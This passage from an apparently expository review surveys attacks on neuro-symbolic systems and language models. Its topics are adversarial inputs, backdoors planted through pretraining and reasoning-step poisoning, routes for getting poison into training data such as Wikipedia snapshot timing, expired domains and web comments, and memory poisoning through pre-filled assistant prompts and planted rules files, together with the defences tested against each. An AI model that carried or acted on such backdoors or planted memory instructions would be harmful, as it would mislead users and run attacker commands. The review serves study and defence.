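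| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with logic | Lost to attack, neural | Lost to attack, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Number of 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Objects in photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
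| Leaf species | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

The row for the sum of five digits is the most dramatic but the least informative, because the neural system had barely learned the task. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test, since both systems did it well without the attack. There, the attack reduced the neural system's accuracy by more than three times as much as the other system's.

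Logic helped where the task had an exact rule that the neural system had to learn from examples. Altering an image can make a network misread a digit, but it doesn't change the rules of addition. The leaf and speech programs identified each class by a combination of features, such as a leaf's shape, margin and texture. One misread feature can prevent a match, which may be why these systems did worse. The attacks on leaves and speech also used smaller changes than the others, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

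Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, looked for a safer way to combine features. In their systems, a network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit, a structure of sums and products, calculates how likely each class is given those attributes. They proved that the average worst-case shift in the class probabilities cannot exceed the corresponding shift in the attribute probabilities. In the digit example, likewise, the attacker moved 0.15 of the probability between digits, but only 0.12 moved between sums.

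The theorem limits how far the probabilities can move, but the most likely answer can still change if two answers have similar probabilities, as happened with the sum in that example. The theorem also doesn't cover systems like Teso's, which discard invalid combinations and rescale the rest, because rescaling can magnify a small shift.

Chen and Zhao then designed a version, RNPC, that tolerates some misread attributes. Their example is a no-entry sign that the system knows as (red, circle, slash). If an attack makes the network see blue, the ordinary circuit finds that (blue, circle, slash) fits "no entry" poorly. RNPC counts any combination close enough to a class's usual attributes towards that class. The number of wrong attributes it can tolerate is

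r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

where d is the smallest number of attributes by which any two classes differ, and the brackets mean rounding down. Error-correcting codes, which repair damaged digital messages, use the same formula.

On sums of five digits, a strong attack on one digit reduced the ordinary system's accuracy to below 40%, while RNPC stayed above 80%. But Chen and Zhao restricted the data so that any two permitted rows of digits with different sums differed in all five digits, which gave d = 5 and r = 2. Real classes are often much closer together. If two speed-limit signs differ only in the number, d = 1 and r = 0, and RNPC cannot tolerate any error.

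RNPC was no better than the ordinary circuit on a set of traffic signs, even though Chen and Zhao had chosen the signs to give d = 3. The network had learned to associate some attributes, such as diamond shapes and the colour white, so an attack on one attribute changed others too. Training the network on attacked images reduced this. The attacks aimed to make attributes wrong, not to move the image towards a particular class. An attacker who knew about RNPC could instead try to change enough attributes to reach another class's neighbourhood.

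*NeuroShield* uses rules only to guide training. The network learns to predict a sign's shape, colour and other attributes along with its class, and training penalises it when the attributes don't support the class. Rules alone made the network less robust. Its accuracy under PGD, an attack that alters the image in many small steps, was 19.9%, compared with 25.5% for an ordinary network. When the network was also trained on PGD-attacked images, its accuracy under attack reached 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for the same training without rules.

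That 17-point gain probably overstates the benefit of the rules. The model trained on attacked images without rules classified only 4.5% of unaltered images correctly, far fewer than under attack, which suggests that its training went wrong. Models trained on images from a simpler, one-step attack give a better comparison, because the versions with and without rules both classified more than 96% of unaltered images correctly. In that comparison, the rules raised accuracy under PGD from 35.0% to 42.7%. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report no attack designed around the rules.

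### Backdoors and the answers that logic allows

The best evidence on backdoors comes from Corallo and colleagues, who compared DeepProbLog with neural systems that had the same image-reading network but learned the rest of the task from data. The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their labels, but could not alter the rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the system saw one digit as an image and received the other as trusted data. In the clothing task, it identified a garment that could be worn with a second, known one. In the driving task, it chose actions based on a road scene. The table shows the attack success rate when the trigger was a small visible patch.

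| Task and attacker's chosen answer | Neural system | DeepProbLog | Most the logic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 9 | 100% | 10% | About 10% |
| Multiplication: 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication: 13 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing: ankle boot | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| Driving: go forward | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Driving: go forward and stop | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is what Corallo and colleagues call the reachability of an answer:

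R(y) = max over z of P(the program derives y from z and c)

Here z is the symbol that the trigger makes the network report, and c is the trusted data, which varies from case to case. To get a sum of 9, the attacker might train the network to read any marked image as a 4. The sum is then 9 only when the other digit is 5, about one time in ten. If the program multiplies the digits instead, reading the image as 0 always gives 0, but the attacker can never get 13 because no two digits multiply to it. An operator can calculate these limits before training anything to find out which answers most need other protection.

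The limit depends on the trigger always producing the same symbol. An attacker who planted ten triggers, one for each digit, and could see the other number might choose the right trigger each time. Corallo and colleagues did not test this.

The driving results show why the protection may matter less in practice. The rules completely blocked commands to go forward and stop at the same time, but an attacker would have little reason to want that. Going forward is a normal action that can be deadly at a red light, and the rules could not prevent it there because every symbol they used came from the attacked image. A trusted second source, such as a map of traffic light locations, would let the rules check the image.

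Logic also gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. With the patch trigger, the attack succeeded on 93% of additions in DeepProbLog and 98% in the neural system. If the network reads a 5 as a 6, then 5 + 8 becomes 14, which is wrong but still a valid sum. With a trigger that subtly warps the image, the attack succeeded more often in DeepProbLog (86%) than in the neural system (56%). DeepProbLog did better on multiplication, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to the large number of possible answers rather than to general robustness.

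Even where the logic blocked an attack, the network had learned the trigger. Its internal representation grouped marked images in a separate cluster when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The backdoor might therefore work if an operator later reused the network with different rules.

Two more bachelor theses from Delft tested systems in which logic guides the training. *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025) studied Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical statements into a training score, in 18 set-ups for adding digits. When Guranda marked one of the two images, the attack's success rate ranged from 12% for a small patch in the corner to 100% for a larger one in the centre. When both images carried the mark, the rate was 0%.

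That 0% overstates the protection, because Guranda counted a success only if the network read each marked digit as 1. In one of these set-ups, the system still gave the attacker's sum, 2, in 45% of cases. It had apparently learned a reasoning shortcut, that two marked images add to 2, without learning that each is a 1. With two-digit numbers, several attacks reduced ordinary accuracy to 0.3%, which any operator would notice.

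*Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025) tested semantic loss, a training penalty for outputs that break a rule. The system labelled attributes of celebrities' faces, and the attacker wanted it to report a moustache whenever the trigger was present. Rules that mentioned moustaches, such as one linking them to the label "male", significantly reduced the attack's success. Increasing the penalty's weight could reduce it further, but made the system less accurate on ordinary images.

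These are student projects on small benchmarks, and Guranda ran each set-up with only one random seed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Their general finding, that the benefit of logic depends on how the rules relate to the attacker's target, agrees with Corallo and colleagues' larger, five-seed study. However, the projects are not fully independent of that study, because one of the theses' supervisors co-wrote it.

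### Proving that an answer will hold

Verification tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter the result, as do the certificates for graph classifiers. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended it to networks combined with probabilistic logic.

Their main example has two rules: a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate, but not both. One network detects lights and cars, and another chooses the action. The probability that the outputs obey the rules is

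p = (1 − car) × (1 − red) × accelerate + brake

where each word stands for the probability a network gives it. The verifier first finds the range of each probability over all permitted changes to the image. Suppose these are 0.7 to 0.9 for car, 0.5 to 0.7 for red, 0.6 to 0.8 for brake and 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerate. The lowest possible result is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, so the verifier has proved that the networks will still probably obey the rules after any permitted change.

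The calculated minimum is slightly too low because it combines the lowest value for braking, 0.6, with the lowest for accelerating, 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. The true minimum is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.612. Finding exact limits is much harder for large programs. In the worst case, the verifier must try every combination of the lowest and highest values. For five images of digits with ten probabilities each, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Manginas and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no version of the core problem is NP^PP-complete, so it would probably remain hard even if a computer could do each probability calculation instantly.

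They therefore accept approximate limits, a method called relaxation. They convert the logic into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attach it to the network. An existing verification tool then passes the ranges through the network and circuit one operation at a time. The tool never proves a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one because the resulting range may be too wide.

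Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sums of two to six digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, it proved 76.7% of the five-digit sums robust. A slower method that handled the logic exactly proved 78.3%, so the approximation lost little. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, the slower method verified no five-digit sums in 72 hours.

Manginas and colleagues also verified the driving rules on dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels, using two six-layer networks. Each image took about 0.09 seconds. The method proved 96.8% of images robust to pixel changes of 0.00001, 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, and many of the attacks described above used changes of 0.03. A failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, but at 0.001 the method could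 not rule one out for any image, even though changes that small are invisible. They suggest training networks to be easier to verify, which should increase the size of change that a proof can cover.

The driving proof also shows only that the two networks' outputs will be consistent with each other, not that either matches the actual road conditions. If an attack made one network miss the red light and the other choose to accelerate, then car and red would be close to 0 and accelerate close to 1. The formula would still give a value near 1, because these outputs obey the rules.

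A proof about inputs also takes the rules and stored facts as given. If an attacker deleted "red light" from the braking rule, the verifier could prove that the car would reliably follow the altered rule. The verifier would also miss most backdoors, because a visible patch changes some pixels by far more than these proofs allow. An operator still needs to control who can change the rules and to know where the training data came from.

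All of these experiments used laboratory models and benchmark data, not neuro-symbolic systems in live use. Even the laboratory evidence is new: Corallo and colleagues describe their September 2026 study as the first systematic evaluation of backdoors in neuro-symbolic models. The attackers in these studies also edited digital files directly. To fool a car on a real road, an attacker would usually have to alter something the camera sees, and the change would have to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

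## Poisoned training data and rule-following in language models

An operator can read the rules used by the programs in the previous section. A language model that reasons by itself has no such rules to inspect, because everything it learned from its training text is stored only as billions of numerical weights. An attacker can still corrupt its reasoning with an input that makes it misapply rules it was given, or with text planted in its training data. Both methods differ from the attacks on GraphRAG, which plant documents that a trained model looks up when it answers.

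### Rule-following as if-then inference

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024), in *Logicbreaks*, define exactly what it means for a model to follow rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". Their example comes from the game Minecraft. A player with a sheep can make wool, a player with wool can make string, and a player with a log can make a stick. String and a stick together make a fishing rod. Starting from a sheep and a log, a player can work out everything in three steps:

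1. {sheep, log} gives wool and a stick.
2. Wool gives string.
3. String and the stick give a fishing rod.

This procedure, which applies every available rule at each step, is called forward chaining. A correct run has three properties:

- It is monotone: no known fact disappears.
- It is maximal: every rule whose conditions hold takes effect.
- It is sound: nothing new appears unless a rule supports it.

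Xue and colleagues proved that a sequence of steps has all three properties only if forward chaining would produce it, so a corrupted inference must lose at least one. If the model drops the log from its known facts, the inference is no longer monotone. If it has wool but never derives string, the inference is not maximal, and if it derives a fishing rod at the first step, the inference is not sound. Here the inference fails even though the facts and rules are true, whereas in the hospital example at the start, all three properties held and the conclusion was false because a fact was false.

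Xue and colleagues also proved that a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out forward chaining on inputs of limited length. It represents each fact as 1 (known) or 0 (unknown) and computes

new state ≈ old state + sum of the conclusions of all applicable rules

before forcing each entry back to 0 or 1. The addition creates a weakness. The wool rule contributes +1 to the entry for string. If the attacker's extra input contributes −1, the total is 0, and the model derives neither string nor the fishing rod that depends on it.

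In small models trained on such tasks, attacks found by automated search made the models forget facts or ignore rules at least 99% of the time and forced an arbitrary conclusion 57% to 77% of the time. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the Minecraft problems. In that model, forcing an arbitrary conclusion always worked, but suppressing one rule while leaving the rest of the output as predicted worked only 11% to 29% of the time. When suppression worked, the model gave the suppressed rule much less attention, meaning weight in its calculations. In one layer, that weight fell from 0.95 to 0.32.

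Xue and colleagues caution that the link between their theory and large models is only correlational. Their tests also cover only rules stated in the input, while a poisoned model learns something false during training, before anyone gives it a rule.

### 250 documents

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiments on poisoning this stage. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, so each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed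 by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

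Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution because they learn from fewer examples. That cannot be the whole explanation, because extra clean data made little difference even when the model stayed the same size. In fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset contained 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. This is probably because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means.

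Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of poisoned examples too small to plant a reliable backdoor on their own. Adding clean examples of the same task made the backdoor reliable, because the model learned from them to associate the odd behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general.

The 250-document result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it may seem, because a model that outputs gibberish has stopped reasoning, and its user will notice. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the absolute number of poisoned samples for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German and, in fine-tuning, for one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. None of these backdoors leads the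 model to a plausible false conclusion.

### Planting a false rule or a false belief

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent was supposed to download and run a program controlled by the attacker when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would already be present on the company's own computers.

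The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose, as though describing how some software works. Documents that imitated a conversation in which an agent obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% for the file-path trigger in the largest model. The prose documents closely resemble a false triple in a knowledge graph, because the model learns a false "if-then" rule from them and later applies it correctly.

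However, the attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, and the 0.1% poison rate amounted to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full rate in the same series of runs. The low-rate figures come from single runs, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at low rates. Their largest model was smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest, and leading commercial models are many times larger than either. The upward trend in the table suggests that size will not protect commercial models, but nobody has shown this by pretraining a poisoned model at that scale.

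False beliefs about familiar subjects seem harder to plant than triggers, probably because true statements in the clean data compete with them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on plausible misinformation. More than 55% of answers flipped from true to false, but only at poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%. The models did worse on commonsense reasoning, but their overall performance held up and their alignment benchmark scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those two measures could have missed the problem. An attacker would face fewer competing true statements on a subject that few documents mention, such as the rare drugs in Yang and colleagues' study.

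### Getting text into the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to poison training data. One targets some large datasets that list captioned images only by web address, leaving each user to download the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images.

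Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would reach an article, and edit it just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer later reverted it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they made no edits themselves and acknowledged that bans and rate limits would lower the figure.

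Six of the datasets have since begun publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download tool can reject images that do not match. This check stops the attack, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one dataset, only 1.1 million matched their originals. The rest failed, often because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Three newer datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Delaying a snapshot by one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions that arrive in time from 50% to 90%.

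Language models train mostly on text from Common Crawl, an archive that stores the text of the pages it visits. Buying a domain later does not alter an existing copy, so the attacker must get text onto a page before the crawler arrives. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a route. They simulated comments on archived pages and followed them through a real data-cleaning process. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the later filters:

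0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried to post comments on randomly chosen pages would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would have to try about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment. Many would not, because they require a login or have moderators.

The gibberish backdoor might still fail at the next stage, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

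### Backdoors in the reasoning steps

Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and developers fine-tune them on examples of such reasoning. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) poisoned only the reasoning steps in such examples. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 clean examples and up to 210 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example had an ordinary question and an unpoisoned answer, but its reasoning switched partway through to another problem, on the false premise that the two were equivalent.

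One set of examples falsely equated the last three digits of a factorial with those of a product of Fibonacci numbers. Other sets linked the Fibonacci problem to a third problem, and the third to a fourth, so that the model might follow the false links from one problem to the next. The trigger was the problem itself, however it was worded. Each switch between problems is an unsound step in Xue and colleagues' sense, because no true rule supports it.

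With 210 poisoned examples, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of tests, but only 14% of final answers addressed that problem. The model rarely followed two false links in a row. Occasionally its output pointed out the discrepancy and argued back and forth about it, but more often the model simply returned to the original problem when it began its answer.

Foerster and colleagues describe this as an emerging form of robustness. As they partly concede, much of that robustness comes from the design of the attack, because training on corrupted steps with unpoisoned answers teaches a model to ignore those steps. The robustness also means that the written steps were a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

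Other attacks corrupt the answer too. *ShadowCoT* (2025) fine-tunes a model so that a trigger leads it through coherent steps to a wrong conclusion. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) changes only the final answer and keeps the steps correct, so someone who skims the reasoning for errors would find none. It reports strong results on five models and four sets of reasoning problems. In *DarkMind* (2025), whoever customises a model for others to use sets up the backdoor, without poisoning any training data. The backdoor succeeded more than 93.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1. An organisation that uses a customised model must therefore trust the customiser as well as the original developer.

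### Filtering the training data

Foerster and colleagues asked another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to flag inconsistencies in their training examples. It flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one set, but also 43.9% of the clean ones, because ordinary reasoning contains many false starts. At those rates, filtering 1,000 clean and 210 poisoned examples would discard 439 clean ones and leave 76 poisoned ones.

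Hu and colleagues' documents would be harder to spot because they read like ordinary technical prose, and the file-path trigger contains no unusual string. In other attacks, the planted behaviour may not appear in the poisoned data at all. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught a model a secret response that never appears in its training data, to trace who has used a dataset. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports an attack that defeats even unrealistically strong filters and works across model families. Clarke and colleagues' result is also evidence against any filter that assesses examples one at a time, because the same poisoned example can be harmless in one dataset and effective in another.

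Labelling doubtful text is a poor substitute for removing it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents clearly labelled as false. The models could recognise the labels when asked but still absorbed the claims, and the labels weakened only the most outlandish claims.

As with GraphRAG, filtering by source looks more promising than judging content. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. These measures do not require a way to detect false statements, but they would not stop an attacker who owns the website. Graf and colleagues did not test how much useful text a developer would lose.

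### Searching for the trigger

A developer can also test the finished model for backdoors by trying possible triggers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens. Trying a phrase similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor, since such phrases mostly failed to activate Souly and colleagues' language-switching and harmful-compliance backdoors. Even the correct trigger can fail. In Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, 32 attempts with the correct string never activated the backdoor on 98.6% of prompts.

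The file-path trigger should be easier to find because it worked equally well with paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. A tester who tried a few realistic paths from the company's own computers would probably have activated the backdoor in the largest model. Testing an agent in the environment where it will work is therefore worthwhile, though it cannot rule out a trigger that is a secret string.

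### Training the backdoor away

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Clean data at this stage removes some backdoors but not others. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after instruction training and 92.7% after two further stages. Graf and colleagues' poison made a 1.3-billion-parameter model favour one company over a rival 19 percentage points more often, but instruction training cut this effect to under 3 points.

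Later training also has mixed results against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples made the trigger work more than 90% of the time, but later training on clean human preferences deactivated it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no such benefit in a one-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor's success rate went from 84% to 86%. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), safety training erased a backdoor added all at once, but one added gradually still worked on over 60% of unsafe prompts.

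Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools but does not correct the false rule. If so, later training should work best when it covers the planted behaviour, but a developer who does not know about the backdoor cannot ensure that it does. Their poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so good test results after retraining are not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

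### Inspecting the model and checking its output

Researchers can sometimes read a model's conclusions from its internal values. Xue and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this in GPT-2, and under attack the classifiers tended to recover the false conclusions the attacker wanted. Churina and colleagues traced their planted beliefs mainly to the later layers and reversed up to 56.8% of the changes by overwriting internal values there. In both studies, the researchers knew which facts to look for, so the results do not show that inspection can find an unknown backdoor, which is much harder.

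Another approach is to have the model check its own written reasoning. *Critical-CoT* (2026) trains a model to flag and discard suspicious steps, and reports success across its test settings. A version without the extra training failed in at least one case, where the model reviewed backdoored reasoning and its output stated that all the arithmetic matched. Researchers have broken most of the published language-model defences they tried by tailoring attacks to each one, although they mainly tested defences against malicious prompts.

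Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each of an agent's actions before it runs. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and ordinary software can confine that command, compare it with a list of permitted ones or ask a person to approve it. These checks don't protect a user who only receives a wrong answer.

An operator who can write the relevant rules and facts as if-then clauses can also have a short conventional program carry out the forward chaining and compare its conclusions with the model's. This check would catch a forgotten fact, an ignored rule or an unsupported conclusion, whether the cause was poisoned training data or an ordinary mistake, without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. Most questions people put to language models cannot be written this way. For those that can, the operator must protect the stored facts and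 rules from tampering.

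## Poisoning found in systems in public use

Researchers ran almost all the attacks described so far against test systems. Records of attacks on systems in public use are less complete, because attackers rarely publish what they did and operators usually find out only when someone notices a wrong answer. Most of the known cases involve assistants' stored memories or ordinary web pages. These attacks are much cruder than ROAR or GragPoison, and most of the attackers needed little technical skill.

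### Marketing prompts in assistants' memory

Many AI assistants keep notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and read them again in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to write their own notes into this memory, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

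In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks such a button and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the note. As in the hospital example, the assistant may reason correctly from a false premise, because it mistakes the note for the user's own preference.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a software package that adds the buttons to a website.

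These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many memories changed, and it acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The true number of companies could be far higher than 31, because the review covered links in emails, whereas the buttons are on web pages. Microsoft's published searches for security teams look for words like "remember" and "trusted", so they would miss a prompt that avoided them.

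Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters known patterns of malicious prompts, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete what it has stored. Some attacks reported earlier no longer worked. Separating outside content probably helps least here, because the link delivers the company's text as if the user had typed it.

Criminals have used a related method against programmers. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes more than 34 malicious packages that the security company Socket found in three public software libraries. The packages were disguised as developer tools and built to steal cryptocurrency wallets and login credentials. They also planted altered versions of the files that hold programmers' standing instructions for AI coding assistants. An assistant reads such a file at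 the start of each session, so an attacker can use it much like a poisoned memory.

### Laboratory attacks on memory

*AgentPoison* (2024) was an early paper showing that a poisoned memory could control an agent. Its attack planted a backdoor in the stored records of three agents: one drove a simulated car, one answered questions and one worked with health records. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with under 0.1% of the records poisoned, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. But the attacker needed direct access to the stored records, and the trigger had to appear in the user's request.

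A later attack, MINJA, needs no direct access. The attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries, and the agent saves the results in a memory that other users share. MINJA's reported rates were over 95% for getting records stored and over 70% for attack success on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites these results but argues that the tests used largely idealised conditions.

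Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who can do neither of these things and merely controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains text that induces the assistant to save a false note about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must store the note, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The researchers tested these stages separately. With GPT-5.5, the assistant stored false preferences from 99.8% of the documents. When a later question concerned a related subject, a memory manager retrieved the note 92% of the time, and a retrieved note influenced the conversation 54% of the time. Multiplying the three gives a rough overall rate:

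0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

Across six models, the overall rate on related questions was 41% to 74% for notes about preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for notes meant to change an agent's actions. The 3% is probably from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only 6.5% of the notes about actions. On unrelated questions, the overall rate never exceeded 5%. As with the attacks on GraphRAG, an attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, but here a rough guess is enough.

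Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in their main tests, so these figures are not estimates of the attack's usual success rate.

The design of an agent's memory makes a large difference to how well poisoning works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems, including Graphiti, which stores a graph of entities and relations. They added one malicious text to the output of a tool in the agent's first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved some of the poison, and the share in which it did what the attacker wanted. The last column comes from a separate test with more varied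 tasks, in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Poison retrieved, basic text | Attack succeeded, basic text | Attack succeeded, text tuned to the system | Attack succeeded, memory already full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti (graph) | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
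| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The graph gave some accidental protection, for the same reason as in GraphRAG. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only relations between entities, which did not include the instruction. *MemoryDojo* tested instructions, and the protection may not extend to planted false facts, which fit naturally into relations.

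The low figures in the last column can also be misleading. For Memora, the attack worked in 5% of tasks but at least once in 45% of runs. Agents sometimes saved new notes after acting on the poison, so deleting the original note would not always have removed the poison.

### Defences for stored memories

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defences, including against attacks they redesigned knowing how each defence worked. The hardened prompt tells the assistant not to follow requests in outside content to save memories, and its wording was refined by an automated search. The combined defence uses simpler wording but also marks all outside content as untrusted. The table shows how often assistants stored a false preference or belief. Cells for defended assistants give the rate for the original attack first, then for the redesigned one.

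| Model | No defence | Hardened prompt | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 0% / 3% | 16% / 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 1% / 15% | 2% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 6% / 65% | 3% / 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 0% / 25% | 68% / 56% |

The hardened prompt seemed almost perfect against the original attack, but it failed about two thirds of the time on Kimi when the attack was redesigned. No single defence was best for every model, so an operator has to test the exact combination of model and defence in use, and test again when the model changes. The redesigned attack did worse than the original against DeepSeek with the combined defence, so results from the redesigned attacks may understate the danger. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table.

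Scanning the text of memories, like scanning documents for GraphRAG, can miss poisoned content that looks legitimate. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four defences against malicious prompts and found their coverage incomplete for this reason. *MemMorph* (2026) had a separate language model audit the stored records. This lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, more than a perplexity filter or a trained classifier did, but the attack still worked on over half the tasks.

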